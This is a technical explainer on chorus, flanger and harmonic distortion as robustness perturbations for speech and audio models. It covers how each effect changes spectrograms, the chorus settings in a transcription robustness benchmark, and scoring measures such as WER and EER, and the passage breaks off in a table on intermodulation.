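# Chorus, flanger, harmonic distortion and DC offset as robustness tests for speech and audio models

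## How audio models receive sound, and what a perturbation tests

Chorus, flanger, harmonic distortion and DC offset can each alter a recording between the microphone and the listener. Chorus and flanger are studio effects, distortion is both a studio effect and a common accident, and DC offset is a fault of recording equipment. Each changes the sample values in a sound file, sometimes nearly all of them, but a listener can usually still make out the words or identify what made the sound.

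Chorus, flanger, harmonic distortion and DC offset can serve as perturbations, which are controlled changes to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. They are useful for testing machine-learning models that transcribe speech, label sounds (dog, siren, rain) or tell synthetic voices from real ones. If a transcription system gets a sentence right in a clean recording but wrong after a mild chorus is added to the voice, its output must depend on some detail of the signal that has nothing to do with the words. Engineers call a model robust if it lacks this weakness.

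### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Telephone speech commonly has 8,000 samples per second and microphone speech 16,000 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*). A typical file stores each sample as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Audio software usually divides these numbers by 32,768, which gives values between −1 and 1, with zero as the resting position of the wave. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz) is a list of 160,000 numbers.

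The highest frequency a recording can hold, called the Nyquist frequency, is half its sampling rate, because a wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for its upper half and one for its lower. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the limit is 8,000 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Most of the information in speech lies below 10,000 Hz, so this limit cuts off the top of that range.

Any stretch of samples can also be written as a sum of sinusoids, smooth waves that each have a frequency, an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). The spectrum is the list of these frequencies with their amplitudes. The sum of a 10 Hz wave and a 100 Hz wave has a waveform that looks like a fast ripple on a slow swell, and its spectrum has only two spikes.

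For speech, the spectrum is more informative. In a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate at a fundamental frequency, say 115 Hz, and also produce harmonics, which are weaker components at 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on. The mouth and throat strengthen some of these and weaken others. The strengthened regions, called formants, do much to distinguish one vowel from another. In a sentence that Jurafsky and Martin analyse, the lowest formant is at about 930 Hz in the vowel of "had" and at 540 Hz in the vowel of "she". An effect that cuts notches into the spectrum or adds components to it therefore interferes with the evidence for which vowel the speaker produced.

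### The log-mel spectrogram

Most of the models in question take one of two inputs, the samples themselves or a picture computed from them. The picture is the log-mel spectrogram, which shows how the energy in a set of frequency bands changes over time. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, is a convenient example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how it resamples all audio to 16 kHz before computing the picture, and Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, spell out the steps:

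1. Cut the recording into frames of 25 milliseconds, which at 16 kHz means 400 samples. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples (the hop), so neighbouring frames share 240 samples.
2. Multiply each frame by a Hann window, a bell-shaped curve that falls to zero at both ends. Without it the abrupt edges of the frame would add frequencies that the sound never contained.
3. Compute the spectrum of each frame with the discrete Fourier transform, $X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$, where $x[n]$ is the n-th sample of the windowed frame and $N$ is 400. The frequencies then lie 40 Hz apart, from 0 up to 8,000 Hz.
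4. Take the squared magnitude $|X[k]|^2$ at each frequency. This is the power there, and the step throws the phase away.
5. Add up the power within 80 overlapping triangular bands whose centres sit at equal distances on the mel scale, $\text{mel}(f)=2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$.
6. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.

The mel scale imitates human hearing, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones. With this formula, half of the bands are centred below roughly 1,770 Hz, in less than a quarter of the frequency range. A change of the same width in hertz can therefore affect many more bands low in the spectrum than at the top, where the bands are wider.

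Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time and pads anything shorter with silence. That gives 3,000 frames of 80 values each, or 240,000 numbers in place of 480,000 samples. A last step rescales them. If $F$ is the energy in one band of one frame, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\log_{10}F$ anywhere in the recording, the model receives

$$\hat F=\frac{\max(\log_{10}F,\;L_{\max}-8)+4}{4}.$$

Anything more than 80 decibels below the loudest point (a hundred-millionth of its power) is raised to the same floor value, so a perturbation that produces only components that faint has no effect. Because the floor is set relative to the loudest point, a perturbation that makes that point louder raises the floor throughout the recording and can erase quiet detail seconds away.

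A change in volume is a simple example. Doubling every sample multiplies every power by four, which adds 0.6 to every logarithm and 0.15 to every number that reaches the model. The spectrogram gets slightly brighter overall, but its pattern stays the same.

These settings vary between models. Earlier versions of Whisper use 80 bands and later ones use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a system built on Whisper. *MetaPerch* (2026), a model for animal sounds, takes five-second clips at 32 kHz, cuts them into 20-millisecond frames with a 10-millisecond hop, and uses 128 bands between 60 Hz and 16,000 Hz. It starts from the magnitude of the spectrum rather than its square. The same alteration to a file can therefore change the inputs of two models quite differently, even before recognition begins.

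### The raw waveform

Other models take the audio samples directly as input. The best-known example is wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a speech model from Facebook that learns mostly from recordings without transcripts. It passes the samples through seven convolutional layers, which slide small sets of learned weights along their input and compute weighted sums as they go. The layers advance 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 positions at a time, so together they produce one output for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each output draws on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, the same length as a Whisper frame. A fixed formula computes the Whisper frame, but training determines what these layers extract, and nothing forces them to discard phase.

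Before the first layer, wav2vec 2.0 rescales the waveform to zero mean and unit variance by subtracting the average of all samples and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling the volume, which brightened Whisper's picture, also doubles the standard deviation, so the division cancels the change exactly. But in the version trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, Baevski and colleagues left the waveform alone and normalised the output of the first layer instead.

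From here on, the two designs are much alike. Further layers turn the input into embeddings, lists of numbers the trained model uses to represent the sound, and then compute the answer from them. A perturbation can change the embeddings a lot without changing the answer, so embeddings and answers need separate measurements.

### The four effects

Chorus mixes a recording with one or more copies of itself, each delayed by some tens of milliseconds. The delay is modulated, meaning its length varies slowly and periodically. This makes one voice sound like several, and music producers use it to thicken guitars, keyboards and vocals.

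A flanger also uses a modulated delay, but a shorter one, usually under 20 milliseconds. Mixing the delayed copy with the original creates a comb filter, which gives the spectrum regularly spaced peaks and notches. As the delay changes, these sweep up and down, making a sound like a passing jet. Studio engineers used to produce the effect by playing the same recording on two tape machines slightly out of sync, but software now creates it.

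Harmonic distortion occurs when equipment responds nonlinearly to a signal, which adds components at whole-number multiples of the frequencies already present. Guitarists overdrive their amplifiers to get it, but overloaded preamplifiers and small loudspeakers at full volume also produce it unintentionally.

Direct current (DC) offset is a constant added to every sample, so the waveform is no longer centred on zero. The usual cause is a faulty or badly calibrated converter or sound card.

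### Tests, attacks and training data

A fixed perturbation does not depend on the model under test. The tester chooses the chorus settings, often at several severity levels (steps of increasing strength), processes the recordings once and gives the same files to every model. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) applied their digital effects this way in *Speech Robust Bench*, a robustness benchmark for transcription systems, and released most of the altered recordings so that others can test new models on identical audio.

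They could not do the same for the adversarial attacks in their benchmark. An adversarial attack on a model $M$ searches for the waveform $\delta$ that maximises $\mathcal{L}(M(x+\delta),\,y)$, where $x$ is the recording, $y$ the correct transcript and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how wrong the output is, with a limit on how loud $\delta$ may be relative to the speech. The search uses the model's weights to find which direction of change increases the error most, so a different model needs a new search and a new file. Shah and colleagues also include a variant that searches for a single $\delta$ to add to every recording. This is still an attack rather than a fixed perturbation, because $\delta$ is optimised against one model.

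A successful attack proves that at least one harmful change exists within the loudness limit. A chorus test gives evidence only about chorus at the settings tested, so a model that scores well on it may still fail against an attacker who chooses the waveform.

Augmentation happens during training, when developers add altered copies of their examples to the data. Developers can use the same chorus code for augmentation and for testing. If a model has trained on chorused speech, a chorus test measures how well that training worked rather than how the model copes with an unfamiliar change. Both are worth knowing, but a table that ranks a model trained with chorus against one trained without it mixes the two measurements.

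It is also often unclear whether a model has already been trained on these effects. Radford and colleagues trained the first Whisper models without augmentation, relying on the variety in 680,000 hours of internet audio. For a later version of the large model they added SpecAugment, which blanks out blocks of time and frequency in the spectrogram but applies none of the four effects. However, that much internet audio very probably includes some processed voices, so even a model trained without augmentation may have had plenty of chorus in its training data.

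### Why the right answer has to survive

A tester scores the model's output on the altered file against the transcript or label of the original, which is fair only if the original answer is still correct. Shah and colleagues justify using special effects by arguing that humans are usually invariant to them, so models should be too. But heavy enough distortion turns speech into a buzz that nobody can transcribe, and a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model is less robust than a person.

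Whether an effect leaves the correct label unchanged also depends on the task. Chorus leaves the lyrics of a solo song intact, so it is a reasonable test for a transcription system. If a classifier's labels include "choir" and "solo singer", however, the right label for the same file is no longer obvious, because chorus is meant to make one voice sound like many. Fake-speech detectors raise a similar difficulty. Most people would say that a real person's voice is still genuine after passing through a distortion unit, but the tester has to decide this before counting errors.

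### How to score the answers

For transcription the standard measure is word error rate (WER). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, define it through the smallest number of word substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that separate the model's output from a reference transcript of $N$ words:

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Take the six-word reference "please turn the kitchen lights off", and suppose the model returns "turn the chicken lights off now".

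| Reference | please | turn | the | kitchen | lights | off | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | turn | the | chicken | lights | off | now |
| Error | deletion | | | substitution | | | insertion |

Three errors over six reference words give a WER of 50%. Insertions add to the error count but not to the number of reference words, so WER can exceed 100%. Nine wrong words transcribed for the same six-word reference would give 150%. WER also weights all words equally, so omitting "please" counts as one error, the same as transcribing "kitchen" as "chicken".

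Formatting can also distort the WER. If a model correctly returns "Please turn the kitchen lights off.", a naive comparison still counts "Please" and "off." as substitutions and gives a WER of 33%. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise the text before counting errors. In a robustness test, the main measure is normally the WER on altered speech minus the WER on the same speech unaltered, which Shah and colleagues call WER degradation. A rise from 5% to 9% is an increase of four percentage points, but it also means 80% more errors, so a reader should check which of these a study reports.

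Classifiers need other measures. Accuracy is the share of clips that get the correct label. It misleads when one label dominates: if 95 clips out of 100 contain no siren, a classifier that never reports a siren is 95% accurate and useless. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision (the share of reported sirens that are real) with recall (the share of real sirens that the classifier reports):

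$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If there are ten real sirens and a classifier reports eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. A classifier that never reports a siren has an F1 of zero. When there are many labels, researchers often compute F1 for each one and take the average.

A fake-speech detector normally gives each recording a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms on genuine speech but increases the number of missed fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. A detector with an EER of 5% flags 5% of genuine recordings and misses 5% of fakes at that threshold. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

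A perturbation can make a detector less accurate in use without changing its EER, because EER is calculated with a new threshold for each set of recordings. If distortion raises the scores of genuine and fake speech by the same amount, the threshold rises with them and the EER stays the same. A detector in use keeps the threshold its operator chose on clean speech, so it could flag far more real people as fake.

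## Chorus and flanger: what a moving delay does to spectrum and timing

Chorus and flanger both mix the original sound with a copy whose delay varies over time, and they differ only in their settings. A delay of a few milliseconds makes the copy interfere with the original, which mainly changes the spectrum. If the delay is longer than the 25-millisecond frames of a typical speech model, the model mostly receives the same material twice.

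### A delay that stands still

Let $x(t)$ be the original sound, $d$ the delay in seconds and $g$ the strength of the copy relative to the original. The output is

$$y(t)=x(t)+g\,x(t-d).$$

Any sound is a sum of sinusoids, so it is enough to work out what happens to one of them. Write a wave of frequency $f$ as $e^{i2\pi ft}$. Its delayed copy is the same wave, set back by $fd$ cycles, and the sum is $(1+g\,e^{-i2\pi fd})\,e^{i2\pi ft}$. The output therefore has the same frequency as the input, and its amplitude changes by the factor

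$$|1+g\,e^{-i2\pi fd}|=\sqrt{1+g^2+2g\cos(2\pi fd)}.$$

The delay lasts a whole number of cycles at frequencies 0, $1/d$, $2/d$ and so on, where crests fall on crests and the factor is $1+g$. At odd multiples of $1/(2d)$, the delay lasts a whole number of cycles plus a half, so crests fall on troughs and the factor drops to $1-g$. These are the notches of the comb filter.

The ratio of peak to notch is $(1+g)/(1-g)$. A copy at 40% strength gives a ratio of 2.3, or 7 decibels (dB). At 90% strength the ratio is 19, or 26 dB, and a copy as strong as the original removes the notch frequencies. Inverting the copy (a negative $g$) swaps the peaks and the notches.

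A delay of 1 millisecond puts notches at 500 Hz and every 1,000 Hz above that, so there are eight below 8,000 Hz. Ordinary recordings can have the same notches, because a reflection off a tabletop that travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound reaches the microphone 1 millisecond late.

The notches are wide. When the delayed copy is as strong as the original, the amplitude at frequency $f$ is multiplied by $2|\cos(\pi fd)|$, which is below 1 for a third of all frequencies. With a delay $d$ of 1 ms, the first notch weakens everything between 333 and 667 Hz. The vowel of "bed" often has its lowest formant at about 540 Hz. In a voice with a fundamental of 115 Hz, the harmonics on either side of that formant, at 460 and 575 Hz, lose 12 dB and 6.6 dB, while the harmonic at 690 Hz gains 1 dB.

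### A delay that moves

Now let the delay change with time. The copy of the wave is $e^{i2\pi f(t-d(t))}$, and its frequency is the rate at which its phase advances:

$$f_{\text{copy}}(t)=f\,\bigl(1-d'(t)\bigr),$$

where $d'(t)$ is the speed at which the delay grows. While the delay is growing, the copy falls further and further behind, so it plays slow and its pitch drops. While the delay is shrinking, the copy catches up and its pitch rises.

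If a flanger's delay rises steadily from 1 to 5 milliseconds over two seconds, it grows by 2 milliseconds per second, so $d'=0.002$ and every frequency in the delayed copy drops by 0.2%. Musicians measure such shifts in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys). The shift in cents is $1200\log_2(1-d')$, which is about −3.5 here.

In the same two seconds, every notch falls to a fifth of its starting frequency. The first goes from 500 to 100 Hz, the second from 1,500 to 300 Hz, and the third from 2,500 to 500 Hz. New notches keep dropping below 8,000 Hz, and by the end of the sweep there are 40 in that range.

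The sweeping comb and the slightly flat copy are two descriptions of the same effect. At 1,000 Hz, $f|d'|$ is 2, so two notches pass per second. Equivalently, the original 1,000 Hz tone beats with its 998 Hz copy, so their sum fades in and out twice per second.

The amount of detuning depends only on how fast the delay moves. If the delay swings by $\pm A$ around its average at $r$ cycles per second, a triangular motion gives a constant $|d'|=4Ar$, and the pitch jumps between flat and sharp at each turn. A sine motion gives a smoothly varying shift with a maximum of $2\pi Ar$. Neither value depends on the average delay, so a chorus at 30 milliseconds and one at 90 milliseconds with the same depth and speed detune the copy by the same amount. A benchmark that varies only the average delay therefore doesn't test different amounts of detuning.

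### Feedback, extra copies and neighbouring effects

Many flangers send part of the output back into the delay. In the simplest version, $y(t)=x(t)+g\,y(t-d)$, each copy produces another copy, and the factor becomes $1/|1-g\,e^{-i2\pi fd}|$. It ranges from $1/(1-g)$ down to $1/(1+g)$. The ratio is again $(1+g)/(1-g)$, but the peaks are now narrow and ringing, and the valleys are broad and shallow. The gain $g$ has to stay between −1 and 1, or each copy is at least as loud as the last and the sound never dies away.

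Feedback also stretches a sound in time. At $g=0.7$ each pass lowers the level by 3.1 dB, so after about 19 passes the sound has fallen by 60 dB. With a 5-millisecond delay, that takes almost 100 milliseconds, or ten frames of a log-mel spectrogram.

A chorus normally has no feedback but may have several copies, called voices, each with its own delay and modulation. The chorus code in Ardour, a free music-recording program, accepts up to 99 voices. Two or more copies at unrelated delays do not produce a regular comb. Their notches fall at different places, deepening each other at some frequencies and cancelling at others, and the pattern changes as the delays drift.

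In 1997 Jon Dattorro described one structure that produces this whole family of effects. The signal $w$ that enters the delay is the input minus some feedback, and the output is a mixture of $w$ and its delayed copy:

$$w(t)=x(t)-r\,w(t-d),\qquad y(t)=b\,w(t)+c\,w(t-d).$$

The type of effect depends on the coefficients $b$ (blend), $c$ (feedforward) and $r$ (feedback), the delay range and the kind of modulation.

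| Effect | $b$ | $c$ | $r$ | Delay (ms) | Modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrato | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0–5 | sine |
| Flanger | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0–10 | sine |
| Chorus | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1–30 | smoothed noise |
| Doubling | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 10–100 | smoothed noise |
| Echo | 1 | well below 1 | below 1 | 50 and up | none |

The settings in the flanger row produce a drastic effect. The notches reach zero because $b$ and $c$ are equal, and feedback raises the peaks to 4.8 times the input amplitude, a gain of almost 14 dB. With the settings in the chorus row, the peaks and notches are about 15 dB apart.

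Dattorro also proposed a "white" chorus with $b=r=0.71$ and $c=1$, which takes its feedback from a fixed point in the delay. If the delay stood still at that point, the factor would be exactly 1 at every frequency, leaving no comb, only the change in timing. That would make it an interesting perturbation for separating the effects of the comb from those of the timing change.

In vibrato, the pitch wobbles, but there is no comb because there is no direct sound for the delayed copy to interfere with. In an echo, the delay is constant, so the copy stays in tune. A phaser sounds much like a flanger and also has moving notches, but it makes them with all-pass filters, which delay different frequencies by different amounts. Its notches are unevenly spaced, whereas a flanger's are always $1/d$ apart. Shah and colleagues' benchmark includes echo, with delays of 125 to 1,000 milliseconds, and phaser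 as perturbations separate from chorus, but no flanger.

The boundaries in the table are conventions, and software doesn't follow them consistently. A copy delayed by 50 or 90 milliseconds is doubling rather than chorus by Dattorro's ranges.

### Delays that fall between samples

At 16,000 samples per second, neighbouring samples are 0.0625 milliseconds apart. A delay of 30 milliseconds is exactly 480 samples, but a moving delay almost always falls between two whole numbers of samples, where the file has no stored value.

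Some chorus code rounds the delay to a whole number of samples. *Corrected copy of soxchorus.c* (Nelson, 2000), adapted from the chorus in the command-line audio program SoX, works this way. If the delay grows by 2 milliseconds per second, then at 16,000 samples per second the read position jumps 32 times per second, or about once every 31 milliseconds. Between jumps the copy plays at the original pitch, and each jump repeats a sample, so the detuning is correct only on average. A one-sample jump is an eightieth of a cycle for a 200 Hz wave, which hardly matters, but a quarter of a cycle for a 4,000 Hz wave, which is enough to leave a small click.

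The usual remedy is interpolation. For a delay of 480.25 samples, software can add three quarters of sample 480 to one quarter of sample 481. This takes little computation, but it weakens the copy's high frequencies. Halfway between two samples, the result is their average, which weakens 4,000 Hz by 3 dB and removes 8,000 Hz. Debian's *chorus.cpp* uses band-limited interpolation, which reconstructs the intermediate values with a low-pass filter. This avoids most of the loss but needs more computation. A tester who cares about high frequencies should know which method the software uses, because neither the jumps nor the high-frequency loss is part of chorus as the formulas define it.

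### The chorus in Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues generate their chorus with SoX. They set two gains to 0.9, the first for the direct sound and the second for the final mixture. The remaining arguments describe two copies. Only the delays change from one severity level to the next, and the second copy's delay is always 10 milliseconds longer:

| Setting | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
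| Delay at the four levels | 30, 50, 70, 90 ms | 40, 60, 80, 100 ms |
| Strength ("decay") | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Speed of modulation | 0.25 Hz | 0.4 Hz |
| Depth of modulation | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Shape of modulation | triangle | sine |

The second level is close to an example in the SoX manual that uses delays of 50 and 60 milliseconds and the same two speeds. According to the manual, delays of 40 to 60 milliseconds are typical, so the two upper levels go beyond ordinary musical use. The top level's 100-millisecond delay is also the maximum given in the comments in Nelson's code, so the scale could not have gone much further.

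The SoX manual and Nelson's code give slightly different strengths for the copies. The manual defines decay relative to the first gain, which would make the copies 0.4 and 0.3 times as strong as the direct sound. The code applies that gain only to the direct sound, which raises the ratios to 0.44 and 0.33, a difference of about 1 dB. With the code's ratios, the copies are 7 and 9.5 dB weaker than the direct sound.

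The depth argument is easier to misread. The manual describes it as how far the modulated delay runs before or after the nominal one, and in Nelson's code both modulation shapes do swing by the full depth in each direction, so a depth of 2 means ±2 milliseconds. The first copy has $|d'|=4\times0.002\times0.25=0.002$, a pitch shift of 3.5 cents. The second reaches $2\pi\times0.002\times0.4\approx0.005$, or 8.7 cents. If depth instead meant the whole distance from shortest to longest delay, both shifts would be half as large, about 2 and 4 cents.

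On either reading the detuning is tiny, and it is the same at all four levels because the depth and speed don't change. By comparison, the mildest pitch perturbation in the same benchmark is a quarter of an octave, or 300 cents. The chorus scale therefore measures how a model performs as the copies are delayed more, and gives almost no information about how it performs when they are out of tune. SoX could also test detuning. Holding the delays at 40 and 50 milliseconds and raising the depth to its maximum of 10 milliseconds would detune the second copy by over 40 cents at the same speed, and faster modulation would detune it much more.

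The same arguments can mean something different in other software. FFmpeg's *af_chorus.c* (2015), part of a widely used set of audio and video tools, descends from the same 1998 code as SoX. But it takes the delay entirely from the modulation, which runs from zero to the depth. The delay a user requests affects only how much memory the program reserves. With a depth of 2 milliseconds, the copies trail the original by 0 to 2 milliseconds, so the effect is really a flanger. A tester who rebuilt the benchmark's chorus in FFmpeg would get four nearly identical severity levels.

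This raises a doubt about the benchmark itself. If the sine shape in the SoX release that Shah and colleagues used works like the one in FFmpeg, their second copy arrives within 2 milliseconds at every level, instead of after the requested 40 to 100 milliseconds. It then adds a shallow moving comb, with peaks and notches 6 dB apart and the first notch never below 250 Hz. Sending a single click through the installed version would show the actual delays, because each copy comes out as a separate click. The figures below assume that the software applies the requested delays.

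The gains are a smaller concern. If crests in the direct sound and both copies coincide, the output reaches $0.9\times(0.9+0.4+0.3)=1.44$ times the input. Any recording with peaks above about 0.7 of full scale could then exceed full scale, and the software would clip the tops of the waves. FFmpeg prints a warning for gains like these. Clipping creates new frequencies, which chorus with a slowly moving delay does not, so on loud recordings the test could mix two perturbations. The average level falls by less than 1 dB if the copies are unrelated to the direct sound at each moment, so a change in volume can't explain much of any effect on a model.

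Shah and colleagues also estimated how much each perturbation damages speech quality, combining a model that predicts listeners' ratings with an algorithm that compares the altered speech with the clean original. Higher scores mean more damage, and white noise as loud as the speech scores 101. The four chorus levels score 39, 48, 54 and 56, while the phaser levels range from 15 to 80. Even the lowest chorus level is therefore well above mild, and the damage barely increases between delays of 70 and 90 milliseconds. To find the point at which a model starts to fail, researchers would need weaker delayed copies as well as shorter delays.

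### What survives in the log-mel spectrogram

A spectrogram can show a comb only if its frames are long enough and its frequency bands narrow enough. The effect of frame length is clearest for a noisy sound such as "s", here in a 25-millisecond frame with a Hann window. The frame contains a stretch of the original and a stretch of the copy, and only the material common to both produces interference. The two stretches share nearly all their material when the delay is 1 millisecond and none when it is 25 milliseconds or more.

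The overlap between the window and a shifted version of itself determines the remaining ratio between peaks and notches. If the delayed copy is as strong as the original signal, the notches would be infinitely deep in an endless recording. In these frames, the average ratio is 23 dB at a delay of 1 ms, 9 dB at 5 ms, 3 dB at 10 ms, about 0.5 dB at 15 ms and practically zero at 20 ms.

The mel bands smooth the spectrum further. With 80 triangular bands up to 8,000 Hz, a band is roughly 105 Hz wide at its base around 1,000 Hz, 230 Hz around 3,000 Hz and 480 Hz around 7,000 Hz. A 1-millisecond delay produces notches 1,000 Hz apart, which are visible across the whole range. At 5 milliseconds the notches are only 200 Hz apart. They are visible at low frequencies, fade from about 2,500 Hz upwards as each band begins to cover a whole peak and a whole notch, and vanish near 5,700 Hz.

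A flanger sweeping between these delays therefore draws curved dark stripes across the spectrogram, close together at the bottom and blurred at the top when the delay is long. In Whisper's scaling, a notch that removes 10 dB lowers the value in that band by 0.25. During a 0.3-second vowel at the start of the sweep, the delay grows from 1 to 1.6 milliseconds and the first notch slides from 500 to about 310 Hz, through a region where many vowels have their lowest formant. A formant that seems to weaken and shift would normally indicate a different vowel. The timing of the speech stays almost intact, because 5 milliseconds is half the interval between frames, but a flanger with strong feedback can ring for several frames.

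For the benchmark's chorus, a 30-millisecond delay spaces the notches 33 Hz apart. The bins of the discrete Fourier transform are 40 Hz apart, and the window blurs each frequency over about 80 Hz, so no comb can appear in a noisy sound. Instead, a fainter copy of the sound appears three frames later, and another copy one frame after that. At the top level, the copies arrive nine and ten frames late.

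Sustained vowels are an exception. A steady vowel repeats itself, so the delayed copy closely resembles the direct sound and interferes with it. The effect on each harmonic depends on where it falls in the comb. In a steady 115 Hz voice, a single copy at 30 milliseconds and 0.44 strength lowers the fundamental by 4.5 dB and raises the second harmonic, at 230 Hz, by 2.8 dB. As the delay drifts, harmonics get louder and quieter in turn, which people hear as the shimmer of a chorus. In running speech, the pitch seldom stays steady for long, so the pattern keeps breaking up.

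The same limits apply to wav2vec 2.0. Each of its convolutional outputs covers 25 milliseconds, so a sound and its copy delayed by 30 milliseconds never fall inside the same window, and only later layers can connect them.

### Consonants and time stamps

Chorus affects the quiet parts of speech far more than the loud ones. For example, when a speaker blocks the airflow for the "t" of "kitchen", there is hardly any sound for perhaps 60 milliseconds. If the preceding vowel is steady and the background noise is 50 dB below it, the two delayed copies together carry about 31% of the vowel's energy. Leaving aside the effect's overall gain, they raise Whisper's log-mel input values by about 0.03 on average during the vowel, and by about 1.1 in the near-silence while the copies are still sounding.

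At the mildest level, the vowel's copies last 30 and 40 milliseconds into the gap, so the last 20 milliseconds stay quiet. With a 90-millisecond delay, they fill the whole gap. This could plausibly explain why longer delays are harder even though the strength of the copies stays the same. If so, the difficulty should level off once the delay exceeds most gaps. The small change in estimated quality between the third and fourth levels fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence.

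Consonant onsets survive better. The direct sound has no delay and is the strongest of the three, so the burst that ends a "t" or "p" still begins in the right frame. But a weaker burst follows 30 milliseconds later, and another 10 milliseconds after that. In English, the interval between the burst and the start of vocal-fold vibration helps distinguish "p" from "b", and for "p" it is commonly several tens of milliseconds. The extra bursts can fall inside that interval at the mildest level, but at higher levels they usually fall in the following vowel, which is loud enough to hide them. The lowest severity level might therefore be the hardest for this contrast.

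The delay should affect when words end but not when they start. A word still starts at the same time as in the clean recording, but its last copy can end as much as 42 milliseconds late at the mildest level and 102 milliseconds late at the strongest. Whisper reports times in steps of 20 milliseconds, so these delays amount to about two and five steps. A tester who scores time stamps should use the clean recording's times as the reference and report start and end errors separately, since averaging them would hide the difference. The tester should also check the file's length, because FFmpeg keeps writing after the input ends until the delay has emptied. The extra length makes any score that compares positions as a fraction of the total slightly inaccurate.

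## Harmonic distortion: what a cubic curve does to a spectrum

Harmonic distortion creates frequencies that the recording didn't contain but leaves the timing of every event unchanged. Chorus and flanger, by contrast, spread a sound over time and add almost no new frequencies.

Software usually produces it by waveshaping, which passes each sample through a fixed curve, so the output depends only on that sample's value. A straight line through zero only changes the volume, but any bend in the line creates new components. The simplest bend that treats both halves of the wave alike is a cubic,

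$$y=x-a\,x^3,$$

where $a$ is a positive number that sets the strength. Quiet samples pass almost unchanged, because the cube of a small number is tiny, while loud samples move towards zero. An amplifier near its limit behaves in roughly this way.

### One tone

Let the input be a single tone, $x=A\cos\theta$, where $A$ is its amplitude and $\theta=\omega t$ advances steadily with time. To cube the cosine, start from $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12(1+\cos2\theta)$ and multiply by another $\cos\theta$. The product $\cos\theta\cos2\theta$ equals $\tfrac12(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)$, so

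$$\cos^3\theta=\tfrac34\cos\theta+\tfrac14\cos3\theta,$$

$$y=\Bigl(A-\tfrac{3aA^3}{4}\Bigr)\cos\omega t-\tfrac{aA^3}{4}\cos3\omega t.$$

The original tone (the fundamental) gets weaker, and a third harmonic appears at three times its frequency. No second or fourth harmonic appears, because the curve is symmetrical. Adding a constant to the signal before applying the curve would also produce even harmonics.

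Total harmonic distortion (THD) expresses the result as one number. Linhard and Bulling (2026), in *The Combination of Several Decorrelation Methods to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation*, define it as the square root of the combined power of the higher harmonics divided by the power of the fundamental. Here there is only one higher harmonic, so THD is simply the ratio of the two amplitudes. With $a=1/3$:

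| Input amplitude $A$ | Fundamental | Third harmonic | THD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.0104 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.000083 | 0.08% |

Turning the input down by a factor of ten makes the THD about 130 times smaller. At low levels the THD is close to $aA^2/4$, so halving the amplitude quarters the distortion. The value of $a$ alone therefore doesn't determine how severe the distortion is. The same setting can distort one person's voice and leave a quieter person's almost unchanged, and within a sentence it affects stressed vowels far more than weak consonants.

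A tester first has to bring all recordings to a common level. Scaling each file to a peak of 1 is a poor method, because a single click can set the peak and leave the speech too quiet to distort. Matching the average speech level is safer, but the peaks then differ between files and need checking.

Another way to control the distortion is to amplify the input by a factor $G$ before applying the curve and divide the output by $G$, which gives $x-aG^2x^3$. A gain of 20 dB ($G=10$) has the same effect as making $a$ a hundred times larger.

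The cubic rises only up to $x=1/\sqrt{3a}$ and then turns down. With $a=1/3$ the turning point is at 1, the top of the normal range. With $a=1$ it is at 0.58, and a full-scale sample comes out as exactly zero, so the loudest peaks of the recording are pushed toward zero. Raising $a$ from 1/3 to 1 therefore tests a different perturbation rather than a stronger version of the same one. A single tone whose peaks just reach the turning point has a THD of 11.1% for any $a$, and this is the most distortion the cubic can add to a single tone without turning down.

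For stronger distortion, *Soft Clipping*, a page of Smith's book on physical audio signal processing (2010), gives the standard version of the curve. It follows $x-x^3/3$ between −1 and 1 and stays flat at ±2/3 outside that range. An input gain sets the degree of distortion.

### Two tones at once

Speech and music contain many frequencies at once, and a nonlinear curve doesn't treat them separately. The cube of a sum $x_1+x_2$ contains the cross terms $3x_1^2x_2$ and $3x_1x_2^2$, which produce frequencies that neither tone would produce alone. This is intermodulation. Errede, in *Theory of Distortion II*, lecture notes for a course on the physics of music, works out the full result for two cosines. In the notation used here, with amplitudes $A_1$ and $A_2$ at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output contains:

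| Frequency | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $A_1\bigl[1-\tfrac{3a}{2}(\tfrac12A_1^2+A_2^2)\bigr]$ |
| $f_2$ | $A_2\bigl[1-\tfrac{3a}{2}(\tfrac12A_2^2+A_1^2)\bigr]$ |
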